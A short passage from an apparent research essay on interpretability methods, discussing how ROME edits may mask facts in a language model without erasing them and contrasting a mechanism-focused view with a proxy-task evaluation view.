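ROME's edits may mask a fact without erasing it. This does not matter to someone who only wants the model to give a new answer, but it matters if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. A proxy task could include attempts to recover the fact, and then both sides would want the same experiment. They would still disagree about failures that nobody has thought to test for. Kästner and Crook want to understand the mechanism because it might reveal such failures, while the DeepMind team would want the explanation to succeed at some measurable task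 before relying on it.
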